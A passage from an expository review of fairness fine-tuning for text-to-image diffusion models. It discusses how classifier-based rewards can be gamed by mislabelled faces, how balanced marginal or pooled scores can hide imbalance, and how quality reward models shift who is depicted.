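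Shen and colleagues recommend training the prompt tokens or the text encoder and leaving the U-Net unchanged. They argue that this encourages the model to keep a "holistic visual representation" of gender and race, instead of manipulating low-level pixels to signal them. The U-Net learned from pictures in which face shape, hair and skin vary together. A new text signal can move its output towards women, but an unchanged U-Net still draws the whole face as it learned to. Training that alters the U-Net can change one feature, such as skin texture, without changing the others.

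The restriction makes this kind of failure less likely but still possible, because a trained text signal need not match any real words and can lead the U-Net to produce images that no ordinary prompt would. On 19 prompts written by real users, the lead author noticed an occasional unnatural face and some noisier cartoons from the text-encoder versions, although the original model sometimes produces unnatural images as well. Han and colleagues, who also train the text encoder, ran a similar check with 16 user-written prompts and found the images almost identical to the originals. This suggests that general image quality holds up, but it provides little evidence about portraits of doctors or engineers, which the training is meant to change.

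### Faces that blend male and female features

Another problem appeared when Shen and colleagues trained one model on occupations, sports, personal descriptions, and occupations in particular styles or settings all at once. The gender gap shrank in all four groups, for example from 0.67 to 0.23 for occupations and from 0.56 to 0.37 for sports. They did not notice a significant drop in image quality, but the model seemed more likely to blend male and female features than one trained on a single kind of prompt. No count supports this impression, or Chen and Foussereau's similar impression that faces were becoming more neutral. Shen and colleagues trained the text encoder by default in these experiments, so their remedy for mislabelled faces does not seem to prevent blended ones.

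A binary classifier has to label an androgynous face male or female. Suppose eight of the twenty doctors clearly look like men, two clearly look like women and ten are ambiguous. If the classifier labels eight of the ambiguous faces female and two male, the count is ten of each. Among the unambiguous portraits, however, men outnumber women four to one. If the developers wanted half of the doctors to look like women, this is reward hacking in the broad sense, because the generator gets a perfect score without meeting that goal.

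The same ten portraits could also be legitimate variety, since some real doctors have androgynous faces. Developers who wanted to show a wider range of gender expression might welcome the ambiguous portraits, though the binary score would not measure whether they had succeeded. Whether the portraits are a problem therefore depends on the developers' goal, which is a good reason to decide before training how many ambiguous faces would be acceptable.

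Human ratings can separate blended faces from mislabelled ones. Raters mostly agree with each other about a mislabelled face and disagree with the classifier. For a blended face, they disagree among themselves or decline to choose. Raters need a third option, because a developer who asks only for "female" or "male" loses this information.

A reward based on counts gives the same credit to a face that the classifier considers 51% likely to be female as to one it considers 99% likely, so the generator gains no reward for moving a face further past the 50% threshold. Shen and colleagues' cross-entropy loss does reward higher probabilities, falling from 0.67 at 51% to 0.01 at 99%, but the blended faces still appeared. A stronger penalty on uncertain labels might reduce them, but it would also discourage other faces that the classifier cannot label confidently. Shen and colleagues warn that defining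 groups with face classifiers may marginalise people with atypical facial features.

### How a small change can flip a label

Mislabelled faces resemble what researchers call adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gives a different answer. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking in image generators as a form of this attack. If $f_i(x)$ is the classifier's score for group $i$ on image $x$, an altered image $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example when

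$$\arg\max_i f_i(x + \delta) \ne \arg\max_i f_i(x), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho$$

The highest-scoring group changes, although the alteration $\delta$ is no larger than a small limit $\rho$.

A simplified classifier shows how this can happen. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 brightness values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the classifier multiplies each value by a positive or negative weight and adds up the results, and a higher total means "female". Let every weight have a size of 0.01. Now change each value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, always in the direction that raises the total. The total rises by

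$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

That is enough to raise the classifier's probability of "female" from 5% to 95%, although hardly anyone would see a difference. If the same small steps went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.015. The directions of the steps matter far more than their size, and for a real classifier they come from the gradient with respect to the pixels.

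Training changes weights that all of a generator's images share, so an alteration has to work on many faces to be useful. Skin texture is an obvious candidate because it appears in every portrait and can change without affecting the features that viewers rely on to judge who is depicted. Shen and colleagues report that training the U-Net led to poorer texture and wrong labels, but they do not show that one caused the other.

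The loss Shen and colleagues used may have encouraged small alterations. Besides the fairness term, it includes one penalty for departing from the original image and another for faces unlike any in a set of real photographs. Altering an image as little as possible while changing its label is close to the definition of making an adversarial example. They anticipated part of this problem and made the first penalty 25 times weaker on faces that needed a new label than on images that could stay as they were. The mislabelled faces still appeared, despite the weaker first penalty and the presence of the second.

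Kim and Sim looked for signs of the adversarial mechanism during training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 by backpropagating through a model of human preferences, and measured how steeply its score fell when they altered the images slightly. Steeper falls went with lower scores on two other preference models, PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). They concluded that training was exploiting steep, isolated peaks in the reward, and developed sharpness-aware training to counter this. The correlations support that account for quality rewards, but less strongly than their size suggests, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated, and because Kim and Sim used other models in place of human judges. Applying the result to fairness classifiers is an extrapolation.

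### What happens at ten and ten

Suppose that after training, a generator produces images of twenty doctors. The classifier labels ten as men and ten as women, but four of the "women" look like men to viewers. The normalised entropy of the labels is 1.0, while viewers still see the original fourteen men and six women, a split with an entropy of 0.88.

At this point every portrait receives a reward of zero under the Fair-GRPO rule, so the reward provides no further correction. The table shows what would happen if the set changed, with rewards given before standardisation.

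| Change to the set | Labels (male, female) | Viewers see (men, women) | Reward for a "female" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10, 10 | 14, 6 | 0 |
| A woman replaces one mislabelled man | 10, 10 | 13, 7 | 0 |
| A woman replaces one correctly labelled man | 9, 11 | 13, 7 | −0.20 |
| Women replace four correctly labelled men | 6, 14 | 10, 10 | −0.85 |

Replacing a mislabelled man with a woman makes the set fairer but does not change the reward. Replacing a correctly labelled man with a woman improves the set by the same amount, but the reward then penalises every portrait labelled female. If the generator reaches a true even split while the four mislabelled men remain, the reward pushes it away from that split as strongly as it originally pushed it towards more women. The other rewards based on label counts have the same flaw, because they are also highest when ten portraits are labelled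 female and ten male. As long as the mislabelled portraits persist, further training cannot be expected to fix the imbalance.

### Whether access to the gradient makes hacking more likely

Zhang and colleagues suspect that backpropagating through a reward model leads to more hacking than reinforcement learning does, and the simplified classifier above gives one reason to share that suspicion. The gradient gives a direction that is almost 400 times as effective as a typical random change, whereas a method that receives only scores has to find such directions by trial and error.

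When the reward depends only on labels, training that does nothing except make rewarded outputs more common produces little hacking. Suppose the original generator's portraits are 69% men labelled male, 1% men labelled female and 30% women labelled female. The women and the mislabelled men earn the same reward, so both groups grow by the same factor. The labels balance when women make up 48.4% of portraits and mislabelled men 1.6%, which is close to what the developers wanted. Serious hacking needs something that favours mislabelled men over real women, such as a penalty on changing the image or a gradient that points towards small alterations. However, real networks do not adjust each output separately. Mislabelled men may be easier to reach than women from the existing portraits of male doctors, and then even a method based on scores could drift towards producing them.

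Zhang and colleagues' experiments offer some support. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with their reinforcement learning method and with two methods that use the gradient, ReFL and DRaFT. ReFL reached the highest reward, 1.29 against 0.85 for reinforcement learning, yet human raters preferred the images from reinforcement learning. DRaFT is the more useful comparison because its final reward, 0.82, was close to that of reinforcement learning. On a separate model of visual appeal, DRaFT's images scored 5.65, below the original generator's 5.78, while the images from reinforcement learning scored 5.92.

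But the methods differed in more than access to the gradient. Zhang and colleagues' method kept training on ordinary images alongside the reward, and their DRaFT run did not. When they removed the ordinary images from their own method's training, its output became grainier and less realistic. Their version of DRaFT also sent the gradient through only the last denoising step, when the composition is already settled and mostly fine detail can change. That alone might account for the high-frequency noise in its images, but it cannot explain Shen and colleagues' result, because their method gave all the denoising steps equal weight.

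Several later experiments show that reward hacking can also occur with reinforcement learning, which does not need the reward's gradient. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when HPSv2, another model of human preferences, supplied the reward, the reward kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe over-saturation. The paper attributes this to how GRPO standardises rewards within a group, dividing them by their spread. When the scores are nearly equal, the spread is small, so trivial differences become large training signals. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) found that optimising PickScore tends to reduce image quality, and that a reward for legible text slightly harms aesthetics.

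A fairness reward could in principle be amplified in the same way. When the split is nearly even, the raw Fair-GRPO rewards are small and mostly reflect chance. If the running standard deviation for the prompt has also become small, standardising scales these rewards back up to full size. Training would then keep making substantial changes to the generator in response to noise and occasional labelling errors.

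Hong and colleagues found a simpler route to reward hacking, in which the reward fails to penalise a defect. They built 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible defect, and compared the scores that each reward gave them. The HPS preference model scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. A reward based on an object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A defect that is not penalised can spread during training if it accompanies a change that raises the score, even if the defect itself earns no reward. This can happen with any training method, and a gender classifier whose output does not depend on skin quality would also allow it.

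*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) also reports hacking in earlier methods that maximise a reward directly, and notes that stopping training before the images collapse does not remove the cause. Stopping early helps even less with a fairness reward, because a mislabelled portrait may look normal and give no sign of when to stop.

Almost all of this evidence concerns quality rewards. For fairness, the evidence is Shen and colleagues' observation with a gradient method and Onoda and colleagues' results with reinforcement learning, in which the training classifier's score kept rising after outside classifiers' scores had levelled off. None of these experiments trains the same generator on the same attribute classifier both with the gradient and with scores alone, and then has people judge the faces. The hypothesis is plausible as a claim about how easily or quickly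 hacking occurs, but it would be a mistake to treat reinforcement learning as protection against it.

### Why a good test result does not carry over

Classifiers also make ordinary mistakes on generated images, especially if they were trained only on photographs. Chen and colleagues tested this with SpaFreq, the classifier used in both HoloFair and Fair-GRPO. They trained one version only on FairFace, a collection of face photographs with demographic labels, and another on about 120,000 images, including FairFace, other photographs and roughly 20,000 images from eight generators. They tested both versions on the same 518 generated portraits.

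| Training images | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace only | 87.2% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Mixed | 97.9% | 95.4% | 92.3% |

For gender, this is the difference between about 66 wrong labels and 11. Training images are not the only factor, because FairFace's own classifier got 92.1% of the genders right on this test. Still, the gender classifier in Shen and colleagues' loss was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so it was probably less reliable on generated faces than one trained on a mixture would be.

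Even 97.9% describes only the images in the test. Suppose portraits come in different kinds, $P(k)$ is the share of kind $k$, and $a_k$ is the classifier's accuracy on that kind. The overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_k P(k)\, a_k$$

Optimisation leaves the classifier unchanged, and therefore every $a_k$, but it changes the shares. If the classifier is 99% accurate on 99% of portraits and always mislabels the other 1%, its overall accuracy is 98%. A test on 518 images would contain about five of the difficult portraits, and the errors on them could easily look unrelated. If training raised their share to 20%, accuracy would fall to 79%. Training can also produce kinds of portrait that were not in the test, on which nobody has measured the classifier's accuracy.

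In the example with four mislabelled men, the classifier labels sixteen of the twenty portraits correctly, or 80%. At an accuracy of 97.9%, four or more errors would occur in fewer than one in a thousand sets of twenty. A developer who found such a set after training should suspect that the error rate had changed.

Chen and colleagues' test provides even less evidence about the generators they later fine-tuned. The 518 portraits came from eight models, which did not include Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the two they trained with Fair-GRPO. SpaFreq's accuracy on those two is unknown both before and after optimisation. It may well have been high at the start, since the mixed training set was meant to help with unfamiliar generators.

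SpaFreq receives both the ordinary image and a version that brings out edges and fine texture. Adding the second version raised gender accuracy from 91.2% to 96.8%, so fine texture evidently helps to identify gender in images that nobody has optimised against the classifier. However, a generator might also be able to alter fine texture without changing the person depicted. The added input could therefore, in principle, make the classifier easier to hack as well as more accurate, and a test on unoptimised images cannot show whether it does.

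The mismatch between test images and actual use is larger for methods that steer an image while it is still forming. d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, note that some of these methods apply a model trained on clean images to a blurry estimate of the final picture. The model is unreliable on such images. The estimate is blurriest in the early denoising steps, when attributes such as gender take shape.

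### Later reports

Shen and colleagues' paper remains the clearest report of a debiased generator misleading an attribute classifier. Researchers still use such classifiers. Of the thirteen earlier debiasing methods that d'Audiffret and colleagues compare, three need a classifier trained on the attribute in question, and two of those date from 2026.

Papers from 2025 describe related weaknesses. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a rival method, Latent Editing, did well on gender balance and on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, but could still produce visible artefacts. The paper does not report wrong gender labels. *DebiasPI* (2025), which adjusts prompts instead of training the generator, lists among its limitations that the external classifier may not be entirely reliable, but it does not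 report any observed hacking.

The shortage of reports is only weak evidence that the failure is rare, because someone has to look at the portraits after training and compare them with the labels to find it. A second automatic classifier may make the same mistakes, and the usual image-quality metrics do not measure gender.

d'Audiffret and colleagues avoid attribute-trained classifiers by describing each group in words. A model similar to CLIP then supplies the direction in which to steer each image. This is still a gradient from a fixed model, so adversarial changes remain possible in principle. In one of their examples, however, the people depicted did change. Of six portraits of women, three became portraits of men. The poses changed as well: with the fairness term alone, all six faces ended up frontal and centred.

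## How a balanced score can hide an unbalanced distribution

A model can get a good fairness score while producing a distribution that its developers did not want, even when the classifier labels every portrait correctly. The score adds up some portraits, averages over some prompts and ignores most characteristics of the people depicted, and each of these choices can hide an imbalance.

### Balancing attributes one at a time

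Suppose a generator produces twenty portraits of doctors, ten of young women and ten of old men. Half of the doctors are women and half are young, so gender and age each have a normalised entropy of 1, even though there are no young men or old women. The marginal distributions (the shares for each attribute alone) are even, but the joint distribution (the shares for each combination of attributes) fills only two of the four combinations and has a normalised entropy of 0.5.

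Many sets of twenty have the same even marginals. If $a$ is the number of young women, they all look like this:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Women | $a$ | $10 - a$ |
| Men | $10 - a$ | $a$ |

There are eleven such sets, one for each value of $a$ from 0 to 10, and only $a = 5$ gives equal numbers of all four combinations. Because Fair-GRPO counts each attribute separately, all eleven sets score exactly zero, so the score does not steer training toward any one of them.

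Where training ends up then depends on where it starts. Imagine an idealised form of training that multiplies the frequency of each kind of portrait by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Because the reward is a sum, the factor for young women is the factor for women times the factor for young people, and the same holds for the other combinations. These factors cancel out in the odds ratio, which measures how closely gender and age go together:

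$$\frac{\text{young women} \times \text{old men}}{\text{young men} \times \text{old women}}$$

Suppose the original generator produces 27 young women, 3 old women, 30 young men and 40 old men in every hundred portraits, which gives an odds ratio of 12 between gender and age. Once this training has balanced both attributes, the ratio is still 12, and the portraits are 39% young women, 39% old men, 11% young men and 11% old women. Gender and age are each evenly split, but they are as strongly linked as before. In a real network the link could weaken or strengthen, but the reward does not target it.

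Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Fair-GRPO optimises only marginal distributions, and they suggest a reward based on joint entropy as future work. Their MGBI also treats the attributes separately, so it would not reveal the problem. This failure is possible in principle for Fair-GRPO, but nobody has shown that it occurred.

Shen and colleagues did measure combinations of two genders and four racial groups. The table gives the mean pairwise gap for three of their trained models.

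| Trained to balance | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| All eight combinations | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The combined gap, in the last column, has a maximum of 0.25, and a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.03 by chance. Training for gender alone greatly reduced the gender gap but barely changed the combined gap, partly because the combined gap changes little when most images fall into a few groups. If a generator goes from putting every image in one combination to splitting them equally between two, the combined gap falls only from 0.25 to 0.21.

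When they added age as a third attribute, Shen and colleagues foresaw that the model might consistently produce young white women and old Black men. They therefore applied their target of 75% young (up to about 39) and 25% old within each combination of gender and race, such as Black men, instead of across the whole batch. On average, 24.8% of the people in the resulting images were old, and the gaps for gender and race were no worse than without the age target. The share of old people also varied less between occupations, with its standard deviation falling from 26 percentage points in the original model to 9. However, the 24.8% is an average over all portraits, so some combinations of gender and race could still have missed the target.

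The obvious remedy, rewarding balance across all combinations, is hard to apply because the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Chen and colleagues use two genders, three age groups and five races, which make thirty combinations, and they generate twenty images at a time. Even a perfectly uniform generator would leave about fifteen combinations empty in a typical group of twenty, so a reward based on these counts would mostly reflect chance.

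Onoda and colleagues trained on ten combinations, five races by two genders. They multiplied the classifier's probabilities for race and gender, so that an image scores highly for "Indian woman" only if it scores highly for both. MultiMaxPO then rewards a set for containing a good example of each combination. If combination $d$ has probability $q_d$ and every label is certain, a set of $k$ images covers on average

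$$\sum_d \left[1 - (1 - q_d)^k\right]$$

combinations. Each term is the probability that combination $d$ appears at least once. With sets of four, a generator that draws only young women and old men, in equal numbers, covers 1.88 of the four combinations. An even generator covers 2.73, so this reward does distinguish between them.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the fairness score for the ten combinations, measured with FairFace, rose from 0.53 to 0.75. A reward based on counting those combinations reached 0.59. But these scores pool the images from all the test prompts, which can hide a different kind of imbalance.

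### Adding up different prompts

If a generator depicts every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man, a set with equal numbers of nurses and engineers will have equal numbers of women and men overall. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the gap for each occupation and then averaging the gaps. In this example, both occupations have the maximum gap of 1, so the average is also 1.

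Onoda and colleagues instead pool the images from 200 occupations, with sixteen images for each, before calculating their main score:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_d \left|p_d - \tfrac{1}{D}\right|}{2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{D}\right)}$$

Here $p_d$ is the pooled share of group $d$ and $D$ is the number of groups. The score is 1 when the pooled shares are equal and 0 when everyone belongs to one group.

The results for individual occupations show how much pooling can conceal. The original FLUX.1-dev produced 65% men across the 200 occupations. If every occupation had that split, practically every set of sixteen portraits would contain both men and women, but only 52% did. For the remaining occupations, all sixteen portraits were of the same gender.

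When they trained FLUX.1-dev on a separate list of occupations, the pooled score and the results for individual occupations favoured different methods.

| Model | Pooled gender score | Occupations showing both genders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.705 | 52% |
| Count-based reward | 0.762 | 61% |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.795 | 56% |

A developer who wants equal numbers of men and women overall would choose MultiMaxPO, while one who wants both among the plumbers would choose the count-based reward.

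The results for race on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are similar. MultiMaxPO raised the pooled score substantially, but the share of occupations with all five racial groups among their sixteen images rose only from 9% to 19%, compared with 86% for a uniform generator. The average number of groups per occupation rose from 3.3 to 3.7, compared with 4.9 for a uniform generator. Of the ten combinations of race and gender, the average number per occupation rose only from 4.5 to 4.6, compared with 8.1 for a uniform generator. Onoda and colleagues illustrate "underwriter", which went from five combinations to all ten, but they chose that occupation because the change was large.

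The pooled score can rise in two ways while the number of groups per occupation stays almost the same. The portraits for each occupation may have become more evenly spread over the groups already present, or different occupations may have shifted towards different groups. Only the first would be a real improvement, and it clearly accounts for some of the rise. For "ecologist", the portraits went from 13 White, 0 Black, 1 Asian, 0 Indian and 2 Latino people to 4, 3, 4, 2 and 3 respectively. A fairness score calculated for each occupation would show how typical that is.

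The training reward compared images made from the same prompt, so a generator that gave each occupation its own race would not have received a good reward. The weakness is therefore in the test, and none of this is reward hacking. If developers used the pooled score as the reward, however, a generator could in principle receive the maximum reward by making nurses and engineers equally one-sided in opposite directions.

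Combining different types of prompt can also hide an imbalance. Onoda and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev produced 91% women when asked simply for a person, but 35% when asked for occupations. A test set with 27% person prompts and 73% occupation prompts would show almost perfect gender balance, even though neither type is balanced.

### Neutral and loaded descriptions

Even a separate score for each prompt depends on which prompts the developers choose. Of the eight generators HoloFair tested, SDXL had the best score on neutral prompts. But its near-worst-case score on loaded descriptions, $\text{CA}_{0.1}$, was the second lowest, at 0.29.

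Entropy for a single attribute can fall sharply when the prompt describes the person. On neutral prompts, SDXL's gender entropy was 0.997, an almost exactly even split. It was 0.47 for a "successful" person, which means one gender made up about 90% of the images, and 0.24 for a "poor" person, or about 96%. Race entropy fell from 0.84 on neutral prompts to 0.09 for a "gentle" person, so one of the five racial categories made up about 97% of those images. Entropy is the same whichever group dominates, so these numbers do not show whether the images follow a familiar stereotype or reverse it.

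FLUX.1-dev came fifth of the eight models on neutral prompts but first overall. It scored 0.686 on neutral prompts and almost as high, 0.670, in the near-worst case. A developer who tested only neutral prompts would have picked SDXL as the fairest model. Chen and colleagues observed this difference directly, but they tested finished generators, not the effects of fairness training. The difference shows a limitation of neutral tests, but it is not evidence that anyone had optimised SDXL to pass them.

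Chen and colleagues took the loaded descriptions from the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory that people judge others mainly by warmth and competence. The score for each description also pools results from several paraphrases. "Successful", for example, includes "wealthy", "confident" and "an executive". If one paraphrase produced mostly men and another mostly women, the two would partly cancel out in the score for "successful". This is a possible weakness, since the published scores do not separate the paraphrases.

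### When the total improves but a part gets worse

Under Fair-GRPO, the near-worst-case score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.37 to 0.56, which seems to mean that results for the hardest descriptions improved. The table shows the combined diversity for all nine descriptions. Each number is the geometric mean of the entropies that Chen and colleagues publish for gender, age and race, which is also how their index combines them.

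| Description | Original | After Fair-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.264 | 0.600 |
| Intelligent | 0.398 | 0.582 |
| Successful | 0.529 | 0.461 |
| Professional | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| Gentle | 0.636 | 0.785 |
| Compassionate | 0.657 | 0.791 |
| Unprofessional | 0.661 | 0.773 |
| Trustworthy | 0.697 | 0.830 |
| Poor | 0.783 | 0.909 |

Seven of the nine descriptions improved, some a great deal. "Successful" got worse and is now the least diverse. "Professional" also fell, but by so little that another training run might reverse the drop.

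The near-worst-case score could still rise because it depends on only two of the nine descriptions. With nine values, the 10th percentile is 0.2 times the lowest plus 0.8 times the second lowest. The two lowest were "aggressive" and "intelligent" before training, and "successful" and "intelligent" afterwards. The other seven don't affect the score as long as they stay above the second lowest, so "poor" could fall from 0.909 to 0.582 without changing it.

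Combining the three attributes hides further changes. Racial diversity rose for all nine descriptions, but age diversity fell for five and gender diversity for three. For "professional", the entropy for race rose from 0.55 to 0.87, which nearly made up for falls from 0.84 to 0.74 in gender and from 0.46 to 0.31 in age. The fall in gender entropy means that the rarer gender went from about 27% of the images to about 21%. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with pictures of a "professional" person and describe the result as near-uniform in gender, but by their own measurements the split was less even than before training.

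The loss for "successful" was avoidable. In the same test, Balancing Act, a method that steers images with an auxiliary network trained to predict attributes, reached a combined diversity of 0.66 for this description, although it did worse than Fair-GRPO overall.

Poor transfer is a simpler explanation than reward hacking for why the near-worst-case score improved while part of what it represents got worse. That score was not the training reward, and Chen and colleagues describe their 10,000 training prompts as neutral, so training did not directly push the generator to make "successful" people either more or less diverse. Training changed how the generator draws people in general, and the change helped with most descriptions but not with this one.

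Onoda and colleagues saw something similar when they trained with their own count-based reward on neutral prompts and tested on occupations. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the pooled gender split went from about 51:49 to 63:37 after training, according to the classifier used for the reward. FLUX.1-dev generates more women than men for neutral prompts, so the reward favoured men, and men's share of the occupation images rose from 65% to 71%.

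A general shift towards one gender could by itself explain the Fair-GRPO results only if "aggressive" and "successful" originally leaned towards opposite genders, because gender balance improved for one and worsened for the other. The published entropies don't show whether they did. It is also unclear what the training prompts were, because one passage in the appendix by Chen and colleagues mentions a separate list of descriptions for training. If the prompts did include words like these, the generator might have increased racial balance while reducing gender and age balance, since the reward is a sum. The results for "successful" and "professional" would fit this explanation. Poor transfer still seems more likely, but that is an inference from published numbers.

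### Attributes outside the score

Training can also change characteristics that are not part of the reward. Shen and colleagues found that old people made up 20.2% of the original model's portraits, but 14.7% after they trained it to balance gender and race. The fairness scores improved greatly, but they did not reflect this fall of more than a quarter in the share of old people.

This observed drop is not a very firm result. The share of old people varies greatly between occupations (the original model drew senators only as old), so with 50 occupations, an average drop of 5.5 percentage points could partly be chance. The cause is also unknown. Training may have led the model to associate women or some racial groups with young faces, but Shen and colleagues did not test this.

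Whether an attribute appears to have changed can depend on where researchers draw the lines between groups. d'Audiffret and colleagues reproduce figures from an earlier study in which the model trained by Shen and colleagues had nearly the same age imbalance as the original, 0.746 against 0.752. This does not necessarily contradict the finding above, because the earlier study used only four occupations and different age groups (under 20, 20 to 59, and 60 or over). If the model started drawing doctors of 35 instead of 50, they would move from "old" to "young" under the grouping behind that finding, but stay in the middle group in the four-occupation study.

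d'Audiffret and colleagues found a clearer case in their own experiments, which steer a finished generator instead of training it. They wanted half the faces in a set to wear glasses. At the strongest setting they reported, the share with glasses rose from about 7% to 39%, but the gender split went from roughly 57 to 43 to 74 to 26. Their measure of imbalance does not show which gender gained. Glasses and gender were evidently linked in the generator, so changing one also changed the other. They conclude that developers should consider combinations of attributes, but this helps only with attributes that someone has thought to measure.

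### One face for each group

The score also doesn't measure differences within a group. Suppose a generator draws the same woman ten times and the same man ten times. Gender is balanced, so a fairness reward based on gender labels would be the same as for ten different women and ten different men. The woman might also be a stereotype, with the same age, hair, make-up and smile in every portrait. Balancing every measured combination of attributes would not solve this, because the generator could still repeat one face for each combination.

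Some training methods indirectly discourage a model from repeating one face. Shen and colleagues penalise departures from the original images, and because those images differ from one another, repeating a single face would incur a high penalty. But the penalty is weakest on faces that need a new label, so it gives the least protection against repetition in the portraits added to an underrepresented group.

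*Debias Anything*, by d'Audiffret and colleagues, addresses variety more directly. A small added network uses the generator's internal activations to predict the finished image's embedding in SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. Two phrases, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", define the steering direction. At every step, the method ranks the images along this direction and pushes half of them towards each end.

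This achieves the desired proportions, but it also tends to make the images more alike, as in the earlier example where all the faces turned to the front. d'Audiffret and colleagues therefore add a second term. They take the generator's current guess at the finished picture, add noise to it, and predict its embedding again. If $m(x)$ is the first predicted embedding and $m(x')$ the second, the diversity term is

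$$f_{\text{div}} = 1 - \langle m(x), m(x') \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they are identical. Removing noise makes a picture more like those the generator usually produces. A typical face therefore changes little, while an unusual one changes more and gets a higher value, so steering towards higher values favours unusual images. After steering in the example with the frontal faces, one of the women looked older, and one of the men had turned his head away and gained a moustache.

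On 10,000 generated faces, the fairness term reduced the gender imbalance from 0.257 to 0.057, and adding the diversity term reduced it to 0.050, a split of about 54 to 46. FID, where lower is better, fell from 54.9 to 50.7 with the fairness term and to 48.7 with both. The diversity term also improved both measures slightly for race but made almost no difference for glasses.

FID mixes realism and variety, so it does not show that people within each group became more varied. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set, is closer to what is needed. In a test with 2,000 images steered towards an even split for glasses, the diversity term raised the Vendi score from 6.47 to 6.72. Part of this small gain may reflect the more even split, since a mixture of people with and without glasses is itself more varied. Researchers would have to calculate such a score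 separately for each group to find out whether a method avoids stock faces.

A diversity score is also a proxy, and pushing it too hard can reduce image quality. d'Audiffret and colleagues tried an alternative term that favours images unlike a set of real photographs. At the highest weight, the Vendi score reached 7.31, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 23.8. Malformed images are also unusual, so a generator steered towards rarity can become more diverse by producing more of them.

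MultiMaxPO has a narrower aim. Onoda and colleagues define diversity as covering a list of categories chosen in advance. A second clear example of a category adds little credit, so the method discourages repetition within a set, but it would not discourage the generator from drawing the same Indian woman once in every set. The method may even encourage stock faces to some extent, because it gives the most credit to the image that the classifier scores as the clearest example of its category. No experiment has tested this.

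The categories do not have to be demographic. In another experiment, Onoda and colleagues used seven colour categories, such as red, blue and dark grey, which they calculated from the pixels. They measured how well the best image in each set of twelve represented each colour. MultiMaxPO raised the average from 0.24 to 0.37, while scoring each image separately left it at 0.23. The same approach could in principle spread portraits of women over different ages, hairstyles and settings, but someone would have to choose and score each feature, and the generator would already have to produce them occasionally.

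## How optimising for quality changes who is depicted

Developers also tune image generators for quality, using rewards with no fairness term. For a preference reward such as ImageReward, PickScore or HPS (Human Preference Score), people compare images made from the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred image higher. CLIP can also serve as a reward, by measuring how well an image fits its prompt. If any of these scores is higher for one group than for another, optimising it changes the mix of people depicted, even though developers usually treat the scores as neutral about who appears.

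Even a moderate difference in how a reward model scores two groups can compound over repeated selection, without any defective images or classifier errors. Suppose the doctors a generator depicts are 70% men and 30% women, all depicted equally well, but a reward model scores the portraits of men 0.6 standard deviations higher on average. The generator makes portraits in pairs, and a developer keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a portrait of a man outscores one of a woman about 66% of the time, and men's share rises from 70% to 77%. If the developer retrains the generator on the kept portraits and repeats the selection, men's share reaches about 83% after the second round and 87% after the third.

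### Optimising the starting noise

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, looked for such effects in several widely used reward models. They used ReNO, a method that improves one image at a time and leaves the generator unchanged. It works with generators that turn noise into a finished picture in a single step, in this case SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a one-step version of PixArt-α. ReNO generates an image, scores it and adjusts the starting noise $\varepsilon$:

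$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \eta\, \nabla_{\varepsilon}\left[\lambda R(x, c) + K(\varepsilon)\right], \qquad x = G(\varepsilon, c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is the image that the generator $G$ makes from the noise and the prompt, $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ is the step size. The term $K$ keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight and direction of the reward. The researchers ran 100 such steps for each image.

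*Bias at the End of the Score* tests whether optimisation changes the people depicted. This required pictures of different groups made from prompts that mention neither race nor gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators produce too little variety from such prompts for it to be practical to wait for suitable images, so, according to the paper's supplement, the researchers searched for noise that would produce, say, a Black female doctor. They first made three reference pictures with FLUX.1-dev, using an explicit prompt. Then they adjusted the noise for 200 steps with a prompt that stated the gender, and for another 200 with the neutral prompt, until the result resembled the references. They did this for fifteen occupations, four racial groups and two genders. The search sometimes failed, especially for combinations that the generators rarely depict, so the groups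 started out unequal in size.

The researchers labelled each image before and after optimisation by comparing its CLIP embedding with those of photographs of real people who had reported their own race and gender. On average, 89.2% of the images first labelled non-White were labelled White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Images first labelled White nearly always kept that label. More than 39% of the images first labelled female were labelled male after optimisation with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

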